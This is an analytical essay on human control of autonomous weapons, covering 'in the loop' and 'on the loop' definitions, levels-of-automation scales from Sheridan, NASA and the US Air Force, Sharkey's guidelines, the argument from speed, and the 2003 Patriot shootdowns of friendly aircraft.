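Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their radio link. Just Security reports that operators still did most of the flying and had to give up control only at the final dive. They could turn the drone away until the dive, when it steered itself towards a target that a person had chosen.

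An enemy can move a weapon's human supervisor from on the loop to out of it by jamming the link between them, if the weapon continues its attack without a signal. This happens without any change to the weapon's software. A designer can prevent it by making the weapon break off when it loses contact, but then an enemy can stop its attacks by jamming.

The target's behaviour can also matter. In a scenario from the same article, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. An operator has approved the formation as a target, and the American directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

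If the drones now search the area for individual tanks, they may no longer be attacking what the operator selected. The article suggests that the attack is arguably no longer linked to the original human judgement. This seems right if the drones cannot tell the original tanks from others nearby, because the operator approved an attack only on the original ones. The weapon would then have gone from semi-autonomous to autonomous because the tanks moved.

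The directive partly addresses this by requiring weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match their commanders' intentions, and otherwise to stop or request further instructions. But its definition of a specific target group doesn't cover how long an operator's selection remains valid after the group breaks up.

A weapon's category can also depend on rules that its users set and could change. Just Security reports that Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator had to make the final decision to attack after the drone identified a possible target. If so, a human was in the loop when the drone was used, but it could have operated with a human only on the loop. Someone inspecting the drone could not tell which arrangement its next user would choose.

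### The quality of a person's involvement

The harbour guard was still in the loop after fainting, because the gun could not fire without a command. DiNapoli likewise argues that the label requires only that a person be present in the cycle, whether "awake or asleep at the switch". An operator who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is just as much in the loop as one who studies each target and often refuses.

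The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whom DiNapoli cites, list nine roles that people may play in automated decisions, all covered by the phrase "in the loop". Some could improve the decision, such as correcting errors or slowing the process down. Others need not, such as taking the blame, showing that somebody did something, or keeping a job from disappearing.

Human Rights Watch tried to address this by allowing for very limited supervision, but did not specify how limited the supervision must be. The allowance also applies only to weapons with a human on the loop, so a weapon whose operator approves every shot without looking would still count as having a human in the loop.

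Kobi Leins, a researcher on technology and international law, and Anja Kaspersen take the criticism further in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021). They argue that policymakers changed "in the loop", an engineering term for a human who could halt a system, to "on the loop", which moved people further away from the machines. (The US Air Force's 2009 forecast predicted the same change, which is at least consistent with this argument.) They give seven reasons to doubt that a person "on the loop" can supervise a complex system.

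The "loop" is a system of sensors, data, software and moving parts that no one person can fully understand. An ordinary supervisor also cannot do anything useful with the software while it is running, because few people can read the code and even fewer have the necessary security clearance.

Leins and Kaspersen also argue that people become bored when they watch machines that mostly work by themselves, and often assume the machines cannot fail. When something goes wrong, the machine may act too quickly for anyone to challenge it. Remote supervision adds network delays and leaves the supervisor with less information.

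Their last two reasons concern who the supervisors are. Only a narrow group of people has access to such systems, and they may not understand or represent the people the systems affect. As automation spreads, fewer people will keep the skills they need to question it.

Supervising a machine doesn't always require understanding how it works. A train passenger can pull the emergency brake without knowing how the brake works, and a sailor who sees a Phalanx turning towards a friendly helicopter doesn't need to read the weapon's code. Supervisors do need some way to recognise that the machine is making a mistake, and the system's complexity matters most when it hides the mistake from them.

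Boredom and speed are more serious objections, especially together. A supervisor may watch for weeks while nothing happens and then have only a few seconds to intervene. More training could help the supervisor act quickly, but it would not extend the time available. These objections apply to particular arrangements, though, and have less force when a person supervises a slow process that gives plenty of warning. They also apply to people in the loop, since someone who has to approve a hundred targets an hour can become bored too.

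Leins and Kaspersen contrast the modern supervisor with Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet Air Defence Forces whose equipment indicated an American nuclear attack in 1983. By their account, he had 30 minutes to decide whether to alert the Soviet leadership, and he concluded that the equipment had malfunctioned. They describe him as a human in the loop with the power to override the system.

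Naming the action makes Petrov's position clearer. He was in the loop for warning the leadership, but the decision to launch missiles was not his, and the equipment he overrode could not have launched any. He worked out what the signals meant, which in Boyd's terms is orientation.

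## Dividing the four stages between human and machine

The phrase "in the loop" describes only a person's power over an action, not how Petrov and his equipment divided the work. Some engineers make finer distinctions by asking, for each of the four stages, who does the work and how much the machine may do without permission.

A driver and a satnav divide the four stages between them. The satnav finds the car's position, collects traffic reports, compares routes and recommends one. The driver decides whether to take it, and steers. She is in the loop, but she may have no idea why the satnav recommended that route.

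### Four functions and four stages

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known scheme of this kind in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split any task into four functions and argued that designers could automate each to a different degree. Marra and McNeil said this model "tracks" Boyd's, and the two roughly correspond.

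| Function | With the satnav | Closest stage in Boyd | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | It finds the car's position and collects traffic reports | Observe | In Boyd's sketch, orientation steers what a person notices |
| Information analysis | It predicts how long each route will take | Orient | Orientation also includes culture, heredity and past experience |
| Decision and action selection | It recommends a route, and the driver accepts or refuses | Decide | Boyd also called a decision a hypothesis |
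| Action implementation | The driver steers | Act | Boyd also called an action a test |

Orientation fits the four functions worst, because "information analysis" covers only the part of it that resembles calculation. The satnav can predict how long the bridge will take to cross, but the driver knows that she got lost on the far side of it last winter and that her passenger hates motorways. Boyd would have put all of this under orientation. The four functions also have no equivalent of Boyd's shortcut from orientation to action.

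Boyd wanted to explain how people win and lose, whereas Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted to help designers choose what to automate. They advised designers to consider first how each choice would affect the person's workload, skills and grasp of the situation, and then how reliable the machine was and how serious a mistake would be. They thought it was often reasonable to automate information gathering and analysis heavily, but that designers should be warier of automating decisions when an error could be disastrous.

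### Sheridan's ten levels

To describe how far a machine has taken over a function, engineers usually start from a scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. Suppose a self-driving car comes to a closed road.

| Level | What the computer does | At the closed road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The driver gets out a paper map |
| 2 | Offers every option | The screen shows all the detours |
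| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows the quickest |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The car turns off when the driver presses "yes" |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts | The car turns off unless she presses "no" within ten seconds |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | The car turns off and announces the change |
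| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | She finds out if she asks why they left the main road |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if the computer so decides | She may or may not find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The car takes whatever route it selects |

Levels 1 to 5 have a human in the loop, because the car does not take a detour until the driver says so. Level 6 has a human on the loop. From Level 7 up, the driver is out of the loop for the choice of detour, and the levels differ in what she learns about it.

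The scale covers choosing and acting, but not how the car classified the road as closed. At Level 5, a driver may be approving a detour around a road that is actually open.

People also disagree about where the scale moves from choosing to acting. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003), in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle*, treat Levels 2 to 4 as concerning who makes a decision and Levels 5 to 9 as concerning how it is carried out. Marra and McNeil group Level 5 with the levels that divide decision-making. Both readings make sense, because at Level 5 the computer has already picked the detour, but the driver still has to decide whether to approve it before the car turns.

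### The Air Force and NASA scales

An older approach assigned whole tasks to either humans or machines. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts, who was studying air traffic control, listed what people and machines each did better. Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that some of his entries are now outdated, such as those giving people the advantage in storing data for long periods and noticing faint sounds.

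By 2002, a team at the Air Force Research Laboratory led by Bruce Clough wanted a graded measure of how autonomous a drone was. The team reasoned that it was writing software to replace a pilot's decisions, so it should borrow its measures from people who studied human performance. For the Air Force, the OODA loop was an obvious choice. Clough set out the approach in a paper called *Metrics, Schmetrics!*

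The laboratory's scale runs from 0, a remotely piloted vehicle, to 10, a fully autonomous one, and describes each level separately for each of Boyd's stages. Marra and McNeil print some cells from a later version, which read roughly as follows.

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flight sensors and a camera on board | Sends data to the pilot and receives commands | Nothing on board; the pilot decides | The pilot controls the aircraft |
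| 5 | Detects outside targets and merges its data with data from elsewhere | The group diagnoses its faults and manages its resources | Plans its own path for present and predicted conditions, and avoids collisions | The group carries out a tactical plan that someone outside has assigned |
| 10 | Knows about everything in the battlespace | Coordinates as necessary | Can be totally independent | Needs little guidance of any sort |

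Each stage has its own column, so a drone can be at Level 10 for observing and Level 5 for deciding. Marra and McNeil describe a drone with such a mix of levels that could track all the objects around it and avoid hitting them, but would need human help with anything more ambitious.

The scale is less useful for studying human control, because it mostly measures what the machine can do. A drone cannot meet the Level 5 description of acting unless it belongs to a group, however well it flies alone. The Level 5 row also doesn't specify whether a person must approve a shot. Young (2007) reports that designers in a NASA programme found the levels too numerous and the differences between them too fine.

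Proud and his colleagues, who worked at NASA's Johnson Space Center, built a scale that describes the person's role in much more detail. They were designing software to manage the flight of a planned spacecraft, the Orbital Space Plane. On Apollo and the Space Shuttle, NASA had left most decisions to flight controllers on the ground. The team wanted to know how many of those decisions the new software should make, but found that existing research mostly measured the intelligence of finished machines.

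They had already sorted the software's jobs into monitoring, analysing, deciding and acting when they noticed that these resembled Parasuraman's functions, and then Boyd's stages. They adopted Boyd's terms because his diagram includes implicit control and feedback, which lets a decision lead to further analysis instead of an action. They took implicit control to mean the guidance software that flies the craft in the background until something intervenes, which sounds more like an autopilot than the practised judgement Boyd had in mind.

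Their scale has eight levels for each stage. Four of them are enough to show how it works.

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person gathers and monitors all the data | The person does all the analysis and interpretation | The person ranks the options without help | Only the person can carry out the decision |
| 3 | The computer shows all the data unsorted, and the person is the main monitor | The computer does most of the analysis, and the person interprets it | Both rank the options, and the person's ranking takes priority | The computer acts once the person approves |
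| 5 | The computer filters the data before showing it | The computer interprets the data, and the person acts as a backup | The computer ranks the options and shows all its results and reasons | The computer acts unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | The computer shows only that it is working | The computer shows a result only if it meets preset conditions | The computer shows a ranked shortlist without reasons | The computer acts and reports only if the situation requires it; the person can override it afterwards |

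To choose a level, the team wrote a questionnaire for each stage. The questionnaire for deciding had 35 questions and identified both the highest level that people would trust and the level that gave the best return for its cost. Designers were to build to the lower of the two.

Trust could depend on details such as the measure a tool used. Shuttle crews and controllers were comfortable basing the decision to abort a launch on the craft's velocity. When a new tool rated each emergency landing site with a single number, to be compared with 1, they found it foreign and never trusted it. The team also asked how often a person would have to guess what the computer "really meant". In its example, an engine is about to fail and the software recommends landing at Morón in Spain, but a controller knows that the engine will run for another 20 seconds and that secondary engines will then fire, which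 makes Zaragoza the better choice.

In the first results, launch was the most automated phase of flight because it leaves people the least time, and deciding was the least automated stage in every phase. The team had not yet calibrated the questionnaire, so these results show only which jobs were more automated than others.

### Two systems with a human in the loop

NASA's scale can show how much the phrase "in the loop" leaves out. Suppose a crew flies a drone by remote control above a road. The drone sends them all the video from its camera. They watch it, conclude that a truck is carrying rockets, decide to attack the truck, and fire.

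In another headquarters, software searches phone records, intercepted calls and satellite images for buildings that an armed group may be using. An officer sees a ranked shortlist of three addresses, but she doesn't see the data or the reasons for the ranking. She picks an address, and an aircrew bombs it.

The scores below are illustrative. They come from applying wording meant for spacecraft to two imaginary systems, and another scorer might give scores that differ by a level or two.

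| Stage | Remotely piloted drone | Target recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 3: the crew watches unsorted video | 7: the officer sees only that the software is running |
| Orient | 1: the crew works out what the truck is doing | 7: the software interprets the data and reports only buildings that pass a threshold |
| Decide | 1: the crew weighs the options unaided | 7: the software gives a ranked shortlist without reasons |
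| Act | 1: only the crew can fire | 1: only people can order and carry out the attack |

Both systems have a human in the loop under Human Rights Watch's definition, because neither can attack without a human command. Both also score 1 for acting. But the crew did nearly all the work leading up to its attack, while the officer did very little of the work behind hers.

The officer's 7 for deciding reflects the software's ranking of the options, which is what "decide" means on NASA's scale. Her choice of address comes under "act", which covers a person's power to approve or refuse. She had the final say over three addresses, but the software had already ruled out every other building in the city. She could not tell whether it had missed a better target, or whether the building at the top of the list was a school.

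The scores show only who did the work, so low scores don't make the drone crew's decision a good one. A tired crew watching blurred video might mistake a wedding party for a convoy, an error that software might have caught.

Averaging the scores would be a mistake, because very different systems can have the same average. The recommender averages 5.5, but so does a gun that a lookout points by hand and that scores 7 for everything else, and that gun fires by itself. Proud and colleagues also warn that a 5 in one column does not mean the same as a 5 in another. The steps within a column are not equally important either. If the recommender gave its reasons, its score for deciding would fall only from 7 to 6, but the officer would be able to check those reasons.

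### Rules for each stage

Marra and McNeil wanted lawmakers to use divisions like these. A rule that a human must be "in the loop" is all or nothing, but most of a drone's cycles lead at most to a change of course. The law could let the drone complete a cycle alone if it will only move through empty space, and require human authorisation if the cycle might kill someone.

The rules could also vary by stage. At the observation stage, they might limit where a police drone can look, or for how long. For a drone on a mission to kill, Marra and McNeil suggest requiring more observation if the first scan shows that it will be hard to judge whether the likely harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. The drone would then have to watch for longer, collect more data or use more kinds of sensor. Their example is a place where children may be present, which the drone might infer from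 someone's height, gait or voice, or from objects nearby.

One proposal would cap the automation of shooting at Sheridan's Level 5, whatever the machine can do. A person would have to approve each shot.

A legislator who wrote "Level 5" into a law without naming the scale could get a very different law from the one intended. On NASA's scale for acting, the computer needs a person's approval at Level 3, while at Level 5 it acts unless someone vetoes it in time. On the Air Force's scale, Level 5 means coordinating with other vehicles. Writing the requirement out in words would be safer.

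American planners similarly treat moving and shooting differently. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the uncrewed aircraft planned to accompany crewed fighters will fly and manoeuvre with varying independence, but a flight lead or mission commander will have to consent to any use of weapons.

Marra and McNeil think the right rules depend on what lawmakers value most. If lawmakers value accuracy most, they could require a drone to spend longer observing and orienting, or to act only when its confidence is high. Such a rule would limit what Marra and McNeil call a machine's assertiveness, its freedom to change its plan without asking. Suppose their robot Hal normally tries only moves with a 90% chance of success, and the only way past the boulder is a jump with an 80% chance. A less assertive Hal would stop and call for help, while a more assertive one would lower its threshold and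 jump. The law could forbid a weapon from lowering its threshold just because it is stuck.

Lawmakers who care most about accountability could require a human to sign off on every attack. But Marra and McNeil say lawmakers could also let the machine decide to kill, as long as a human answered for its mistakes. This is a large concession, because a commander who may go to prison for a drone's errors can't stop a particular shot, though she has good reason to be careful about where she sends the drone.

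### Sharkey's levels and the short veto

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks a machine should not reach Sheridan's Level 5. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) adapted Sheridan's levels to weapons and reduced their number to five.

| Sharkey's level | Closest on Sheridan's scale | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
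| 1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Acceptable, if the person understands the current situation and has time to think |
| 2. Software lists targets and a person chooses | 2 or 3 | Acceptable only if the person really deliberates |
| 3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it | 5 | Unacceptable |
| 4. Software selects a target and a person has limited time for a veto | 6 | Unacceptable |
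| 5. Software selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

Sharkey bases his verdicts on the psychology of reasoning. People reason quickly and automatically when they catch a ball or recognise a face, and slowly and deliberately when they check a tax return. Automatic reasoning tends to suppress doubt, favour whatever confirms a first impression and overlook missing evidence. Sharkey argues that a person needs deliberate reasoning to judge a target, and that a target the software has already selected encourages automatic reasoning.

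A short veto period makes this worse, because an operator with eight seconds has no time to deliberate. Sharkey also objects that the laws of war require soldiers to presume that someone is a civilian when in doubt. Suppose an operator sees a man carrying a long object and can't tell whether it is a rifle or a spade. If she is still unsure when the eight seconds run out, the weapon fires and kills him, even though her doubt legally required her to treat him as a civilian.

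A longer veto period would help with the psychological problem but not the legal one, since the weapon would still fire if the operator were unsure after ten minutes. Both objections are weaker for a gun like the Phalanx because an incoming missile carries no civilians, although the gun might misclassify an airliner as a missile.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) allow for such differences. They keep five levels much like Sharkey's but attach them to "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will carry out the mission, and the "then" part states what kind of human control the law requires. One rule might permit human control by veto for a gun that defends a ship from missiles in the open sea, and another might require full human deliberation before any attack in a town.

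Sharkey disagrees most clearly with Marra and McNeil about whether a person can be asked to approve a single proposed target, which they would allow and he would not. The number of targets on the screen probably matters less than the time and evidence the person has. Sharkey has a point that a lone proposal invites a quick "yes", whereas a list at least calls for a comparison. But the officer with three addresses had a list, and she could have picked the top one every time without thinking. She also could not compare it with anything the software had left out. An operator who has one proposal, all the evidence for it and no deadline seems better placed than she was.

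### Where one stage ends

All these proposals depend on telling one stage from the next. But the stages overlap in time, and Marra and McNeil concede that regulators may be unable to divide the loop cleanly.

Their rule about children shows why observation is hard to separate from orientation. The drone has to watch for longer if its first scan suggests that children are present, but deciding that a small figure may be a child is already orientation. While the drone watches, it keeps interpreting what it sees and uses that interpretation to decide where to point the camera next. An inspector could use a clock to check that the drone had watched for five minutes, but not whether it had spent them looking at the playground or the car park.

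Engineers also assign the same task to different stages. On NASA's scale, listing options belongs to "orient" and ranking them belongs to "decide". But Proud and his colleagues place Sheridan's Level 2, at which the computer offers a complete set of options, under "decide". A law that limited automation at the "decide" stage might therefore apply or not apply to software that lists targets, depending on whose definition the court used.

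People and machines also often share a stage. For example, the drone's software might draw a box around a moving truck, and the operator might then look at the truck and see the rockets, so both helped observe it. NASA's middle levels allow for sharing by stating whose ranking takes priority. This only helps when the two disagree, and they may never disagree if the operator sees the computer's ranking before forming her own.

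Some machines don't have four separate stages. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia described a neural network that took images from a camera at the front of a car and produced steering commands. They had trained it on recordings of human drivers. It had no separate parts for finding lane markings or for drawing up possible paths and choosing one. A regulator could not inspect or switch off a separate component for "orienting" or "deciding", though an engineer could apply either label to everything between the image and the command. In this respect the network is rather like Boyd's shortcut from orientation to action.

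This weakens some rules less than others. If a network of this kind aimed a gun, its makers could still put a switch between the network and the trigger so that the gun could not fire without a person's approval. The cap on shooting would still work, because it applies to an action that anyone can identify from outside. A rule about how the machine must weigh its options would have nothing to apply to. Requiring approval is harder for steering than for shooting, because a car constantly makes small corrections and nobody could approve each one.

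One question in NASA's questionnaire is how well a person can understand the way a function works. Neural networks score low on it, which lowers the recommended level of automation.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The board, a committee of outside experts, had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and concluded that they did little to help designers and wasted time and money on arguments over definitions.

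The board objected that a level seems to describe a whole vehicle for a whole mission, although a drone may do several jobs at once, with the work divided differently in each. The drone might hold its course by itself while a person decides where to point the camera, and this arrangement might change when it reaches the target. A numbered scale also suggests that a higher number is better. The board found that the armed services had turned Sheridan's levels into roadmaps, with full autonomy at the top, and that developers who followed them added clever functions without considering what people would have to do when those functions failed. The resulting machines were brittle and sometimes needed more staff than before.

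The board proposed examining a design in three ways instead of using levels. The first is to look at how it divides the work at each rank, from the operator of a single drone to the commander of the mission. The second is to follow the mission through its phases and look at how the division changes when something goes wrong. The third is to examine what the design gives up, since a planner that finds the best route in known conditions may do badly when conditions change.

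Those who still use levels can reply that most of these objections are to using them badly. The board says Sheridan meant his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are working together at a given moment, not as stages to progress through. Nine years earlier, Proud and his colleagues had complained that designers treated complete autonomy as the goal, and had insisted on a separate level for each function. Under that scheme, a drone that holds its own course while a person points the camera has one level for steering and another for the camera.

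*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) reports the work of a group that also changed its scale. The group, which included Clough and one of the NASA authors, began with "levels of autonomy" but renamed its central idea "contextual autonomous capability", which also accounts for the complexity of the mission and surroundings. A robot that crosses an empty car park without help is as independent as one that searches a collapsed building without help, but they get very different descriptions under this scheme.

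People within the Pentagon also kept using levels of autonomy. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of its chief scientist, set them separately for each function and let them change over time. The Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) uses them to help pilots and engineers understand each other. In one example, pilots ask for an uncrewed "missile truck" that can manage every phase of flight without direct control, and engineers translate this into a range from Level 3 to Level 5. Heather Penney of the institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force needed an agreed vocabulary and could not rely on a "you know it when you see it" definition of autonomy. The argument has continued outside the armed forces, and Newman's *Coming to Terms* (2020) called the whole idea of levels of autonomy in aviation "unsound".

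The replies deal well with the complaint about whole vehicles but are less convincing on the board's other main complaint, that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how it works with people. Scoring each stage separately still treats the work as done by the person, the machine or some mix of the two. Two officers using the same target recommender would have the same scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1, even if one had an analyst down the corridor who could open the original images and regularly told her the software was wrong, while the other had a phone number that nobody answered at night.

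## Speed and the pressure to remove people from the cycle

An officer can consult an analyst only if there is time. Many military planners expect that time to disappear, because machines will go from sensing to acting too quickly for people to take part.

### The argument from speed

The argument for taking people out of the cycle has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a fight, the side that completes its decision cycle faster wins.
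2. Machines can complete the cycle faster than people.
3. A person who takes part in a machine's cycle slows it down.
4. A side that wants to win must therefore move its people from in the loop to on the loop, and eventually out of it.

Boyd himself seems to supply the first premise. He said that to win, "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", in a passage that opens *The OODA Loop, Pt. 2* (Baillergeon and Sutherland, 2013).

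The clearest official statement of the argument is in the U.S. Air Force's 2009 flight plan for unmanned aircraft, which forecast an OODA loop lasting micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. At such speeds, the planners wrote, the loop "moves toward becoming a 'perceive and act' vector", a direct path from sensing to acting with no separate stages for orienting and deciding. They compared future drones to a chess master who outplays proficient opponents.

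The Air Force attached conditions to its proposal for autonomous machines. It left the decision on whether a machine may make lethal decisions to political and military leaders, and wanted them to settle it soon, before the technology developed without their guidance. Commanders would choose how much autonomy to allow for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of one, much as they already set rules of engagement. People would watch the operation and could override the machine "instantaneously".

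The promise of a human override is hard to reconcile with the forecast of a one-microsecond cycle. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal, and in that time the machine would complete 250,000 cycles. An override could stop the drone's next attack or cut short a long one, but it would come too late to stop the decision that prompted it.

The nanosecond figure is also doubtful. A radar signal travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and takes about 167 microseconds to reach an aircraft 25 kilometres away and return. Only the calculation in the middle of the cycle could be as fast as claimed. Launching a missile or turning a drone takes far longer than the calculation or the radar signal's round trip.

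Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, are more cautious. They expect hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, to push cycle times towards zero and to move people from in the loop to on it, and then perhaps out of it. But they consider a human in the loop mandatory during testing, training and early use. Except when there is almost no time left, they prefer "management by consent", which resembles keeping a person in the loop, to "management by exception", which resembles putting a person on the loop.

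### The timing condition

Whether a person has time to approve a shot depends on the task. Suppose a weapon has *T* seconds between detecting a threat and the last moment at which firing would be useful. The machine takes *m* seconds to identify the threat, and the person takes *h* seconds to notice the proposal to fire, understand it, decide and press the button. Approval is possible only if *m* + *h* is no greater than *T*.

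A person with a veto must notice the alert, understand what the machine is about to do and complete the command to stop it before the action becomes irreversible. A bullet cannot be stopped once the gun fires, but a missile that accepts a command to turn away can still be diverted after launch.

Suppose a missile flies towards a base at 700 metres a second. The base's radar detects it at 25 kilometres, and the defenders must engage it before it comes within 5 kilometres. The missile covers the 20 kilometres between those points in 28.6 seconds. If the computer spends the first 10 seconds tracking and classifying it, the operator has 18.6 seconds to approve the shot. That is enough time to read a screen and perhaps ask a colleague one question. If ten missiles arrive together and the operator has to judge each separately, he or she has less than two seconds for each.

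| Situation | Time for the operator |
|---|---|
| One missile at 700 m/s, detected at 25 km, 10 s of tracking | 18.6 s |
| Ten such missiles, one operator | 1.9 s each |
| Ten such missiles, two operators | 3.7 s each |
| One missile at 1,700 m/s, about five times the speed of sound | 1.8 s |
| One missile at 700 m/s, detected at 50 km | 54.3 s |
| One missile at 700 m/s, detected at 25 km, 5 s of tracking | 23.6 s |

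The first four rows support the argument from speed, but the last two suggest other remedies. Doubling the radar's range nearly triples the operator's time. Halving the computer's tracking time gives her five more seconds, so a faster machine can help keep a person in the cycle. The operator might also treat the ten missiles as one raid and spend the whole 18.6 seconds judging whether it is real, though she could then miss an airliner among them.

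Moving the operator from in the loop, where she must approve each shot, to on the loop, where she can only veto it, saves less time than it seems to. If the weapon fires as soon as it finishes tracking and the shot cannot be recalled, she can veto it only if she has been following the track from the start. An operator in the loop could approve the shot in four seconds, but giving an operator on the loop eight seconds to veto it means the weapon must wait all eight, while the missile comes 5.6 kilometres closer.

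If approval comes too late, the missile gets through, whereas a late veto may let the weapon destroy something friendly.

The time a person needs also depends on what she knew before the alarm. Cowen and Williams give the example of an uncrewed boat that holds its position by running its engine harder as seaweed fouls the propeller. If the software compensates silently until it no longer can, the operator learns of the problem only when the boat is failing. They want the software to report how hard it is compensating, and how fast that is changing, so the operator already understands the problem when she has to act.

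### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, a ground-based US Army system for defense against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as having "automated operations" with "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A human who can only override the system is on the loop, rather than in it, by Human Rights Watch's definition.

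In Iraq, commanders assigned Patriot crews to stop ballistic missiles, not to shoot at aircraft. The crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, and was at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what an RAF board of inquiry found.

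The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the object an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but no reply came. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired.

The board listed eight contributory factors. Several concerned decisions that people had made long before that minute began:

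- **Classification.** The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many kinds found around the world. It was so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted it. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- **Training.** The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms.
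- **Communications.** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot could also have used a second, unencrypted identification code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it.

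The last items on the list were the rules of engagement, the Tornado's route and the instructions to aircrew. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had failed, so they could not follow the procedure for aircraft with failed transponders.

The board used "autonomous" to mean that the battery's crew was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was working without its crew. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Central Command found no negligence.

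The crew had about a minute, over three times as long as the operator's 18.6 seconds in the missile example, so the timing condition, which is necessary but not sufficient, does not explain the shot. They had time to approve or refuse, but they had little information that could lead them to doubt the symbol, and their training discouraged them from doing so. The board found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

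Better communications did not prevent the second shootdown. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), drawing on Central Command's summary, reports that one Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the same aircraft, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery.

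Each report made the others more convincing, and operators in all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered two launches, which killed the pilot. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not specify how.

Three groups of people could have objected, and none did. Their agreement was poor evidence because they did not reach it independently. The operators relied on the same kind of equipment, and the command centre and the second battery formed their views within seconds of the first report.

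The Defense Science Board (2005) considered the two incidents in the context of the whole campaign. (In a third incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.) Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas and almost certainly destroyed every one, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board found the Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for a campaign in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

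The ratio matters because it affects what share of alarms are false. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile and never overlooks a real one. In Iraq it would have raised about four false alarms and nine true ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been wrong. With the same software, a crew that trusts every alarm may be behaving recklessly in the first case and sensibly in the second.

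The Army then asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory, and his colleagues to explain how its air defenders had reached this position. The general who commissioned the work was worried about "absolute trust in automation". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes choices that accumulated over a long period. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without checking whether people could do it. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. The Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged people to trust it.

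Over about 25 years, the operators' job had gradually changed from controlling the system to supervising it, while their training still consisted largely of drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. According to Breaking Defense, Hawley later wrote in a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

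*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, instead traces the 2003 malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. It argues that a better culture within the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. The two accounts partly agree, since Hawley also blames design, and the overly broad description of a missile was in the computer before any crew used it. But the British finding about delay suggests that the crew could have made a difference.

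Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley wanted soldiers to be the "ultimate decision makers" on firing. The board wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios that included events they hadn't been briefed on.

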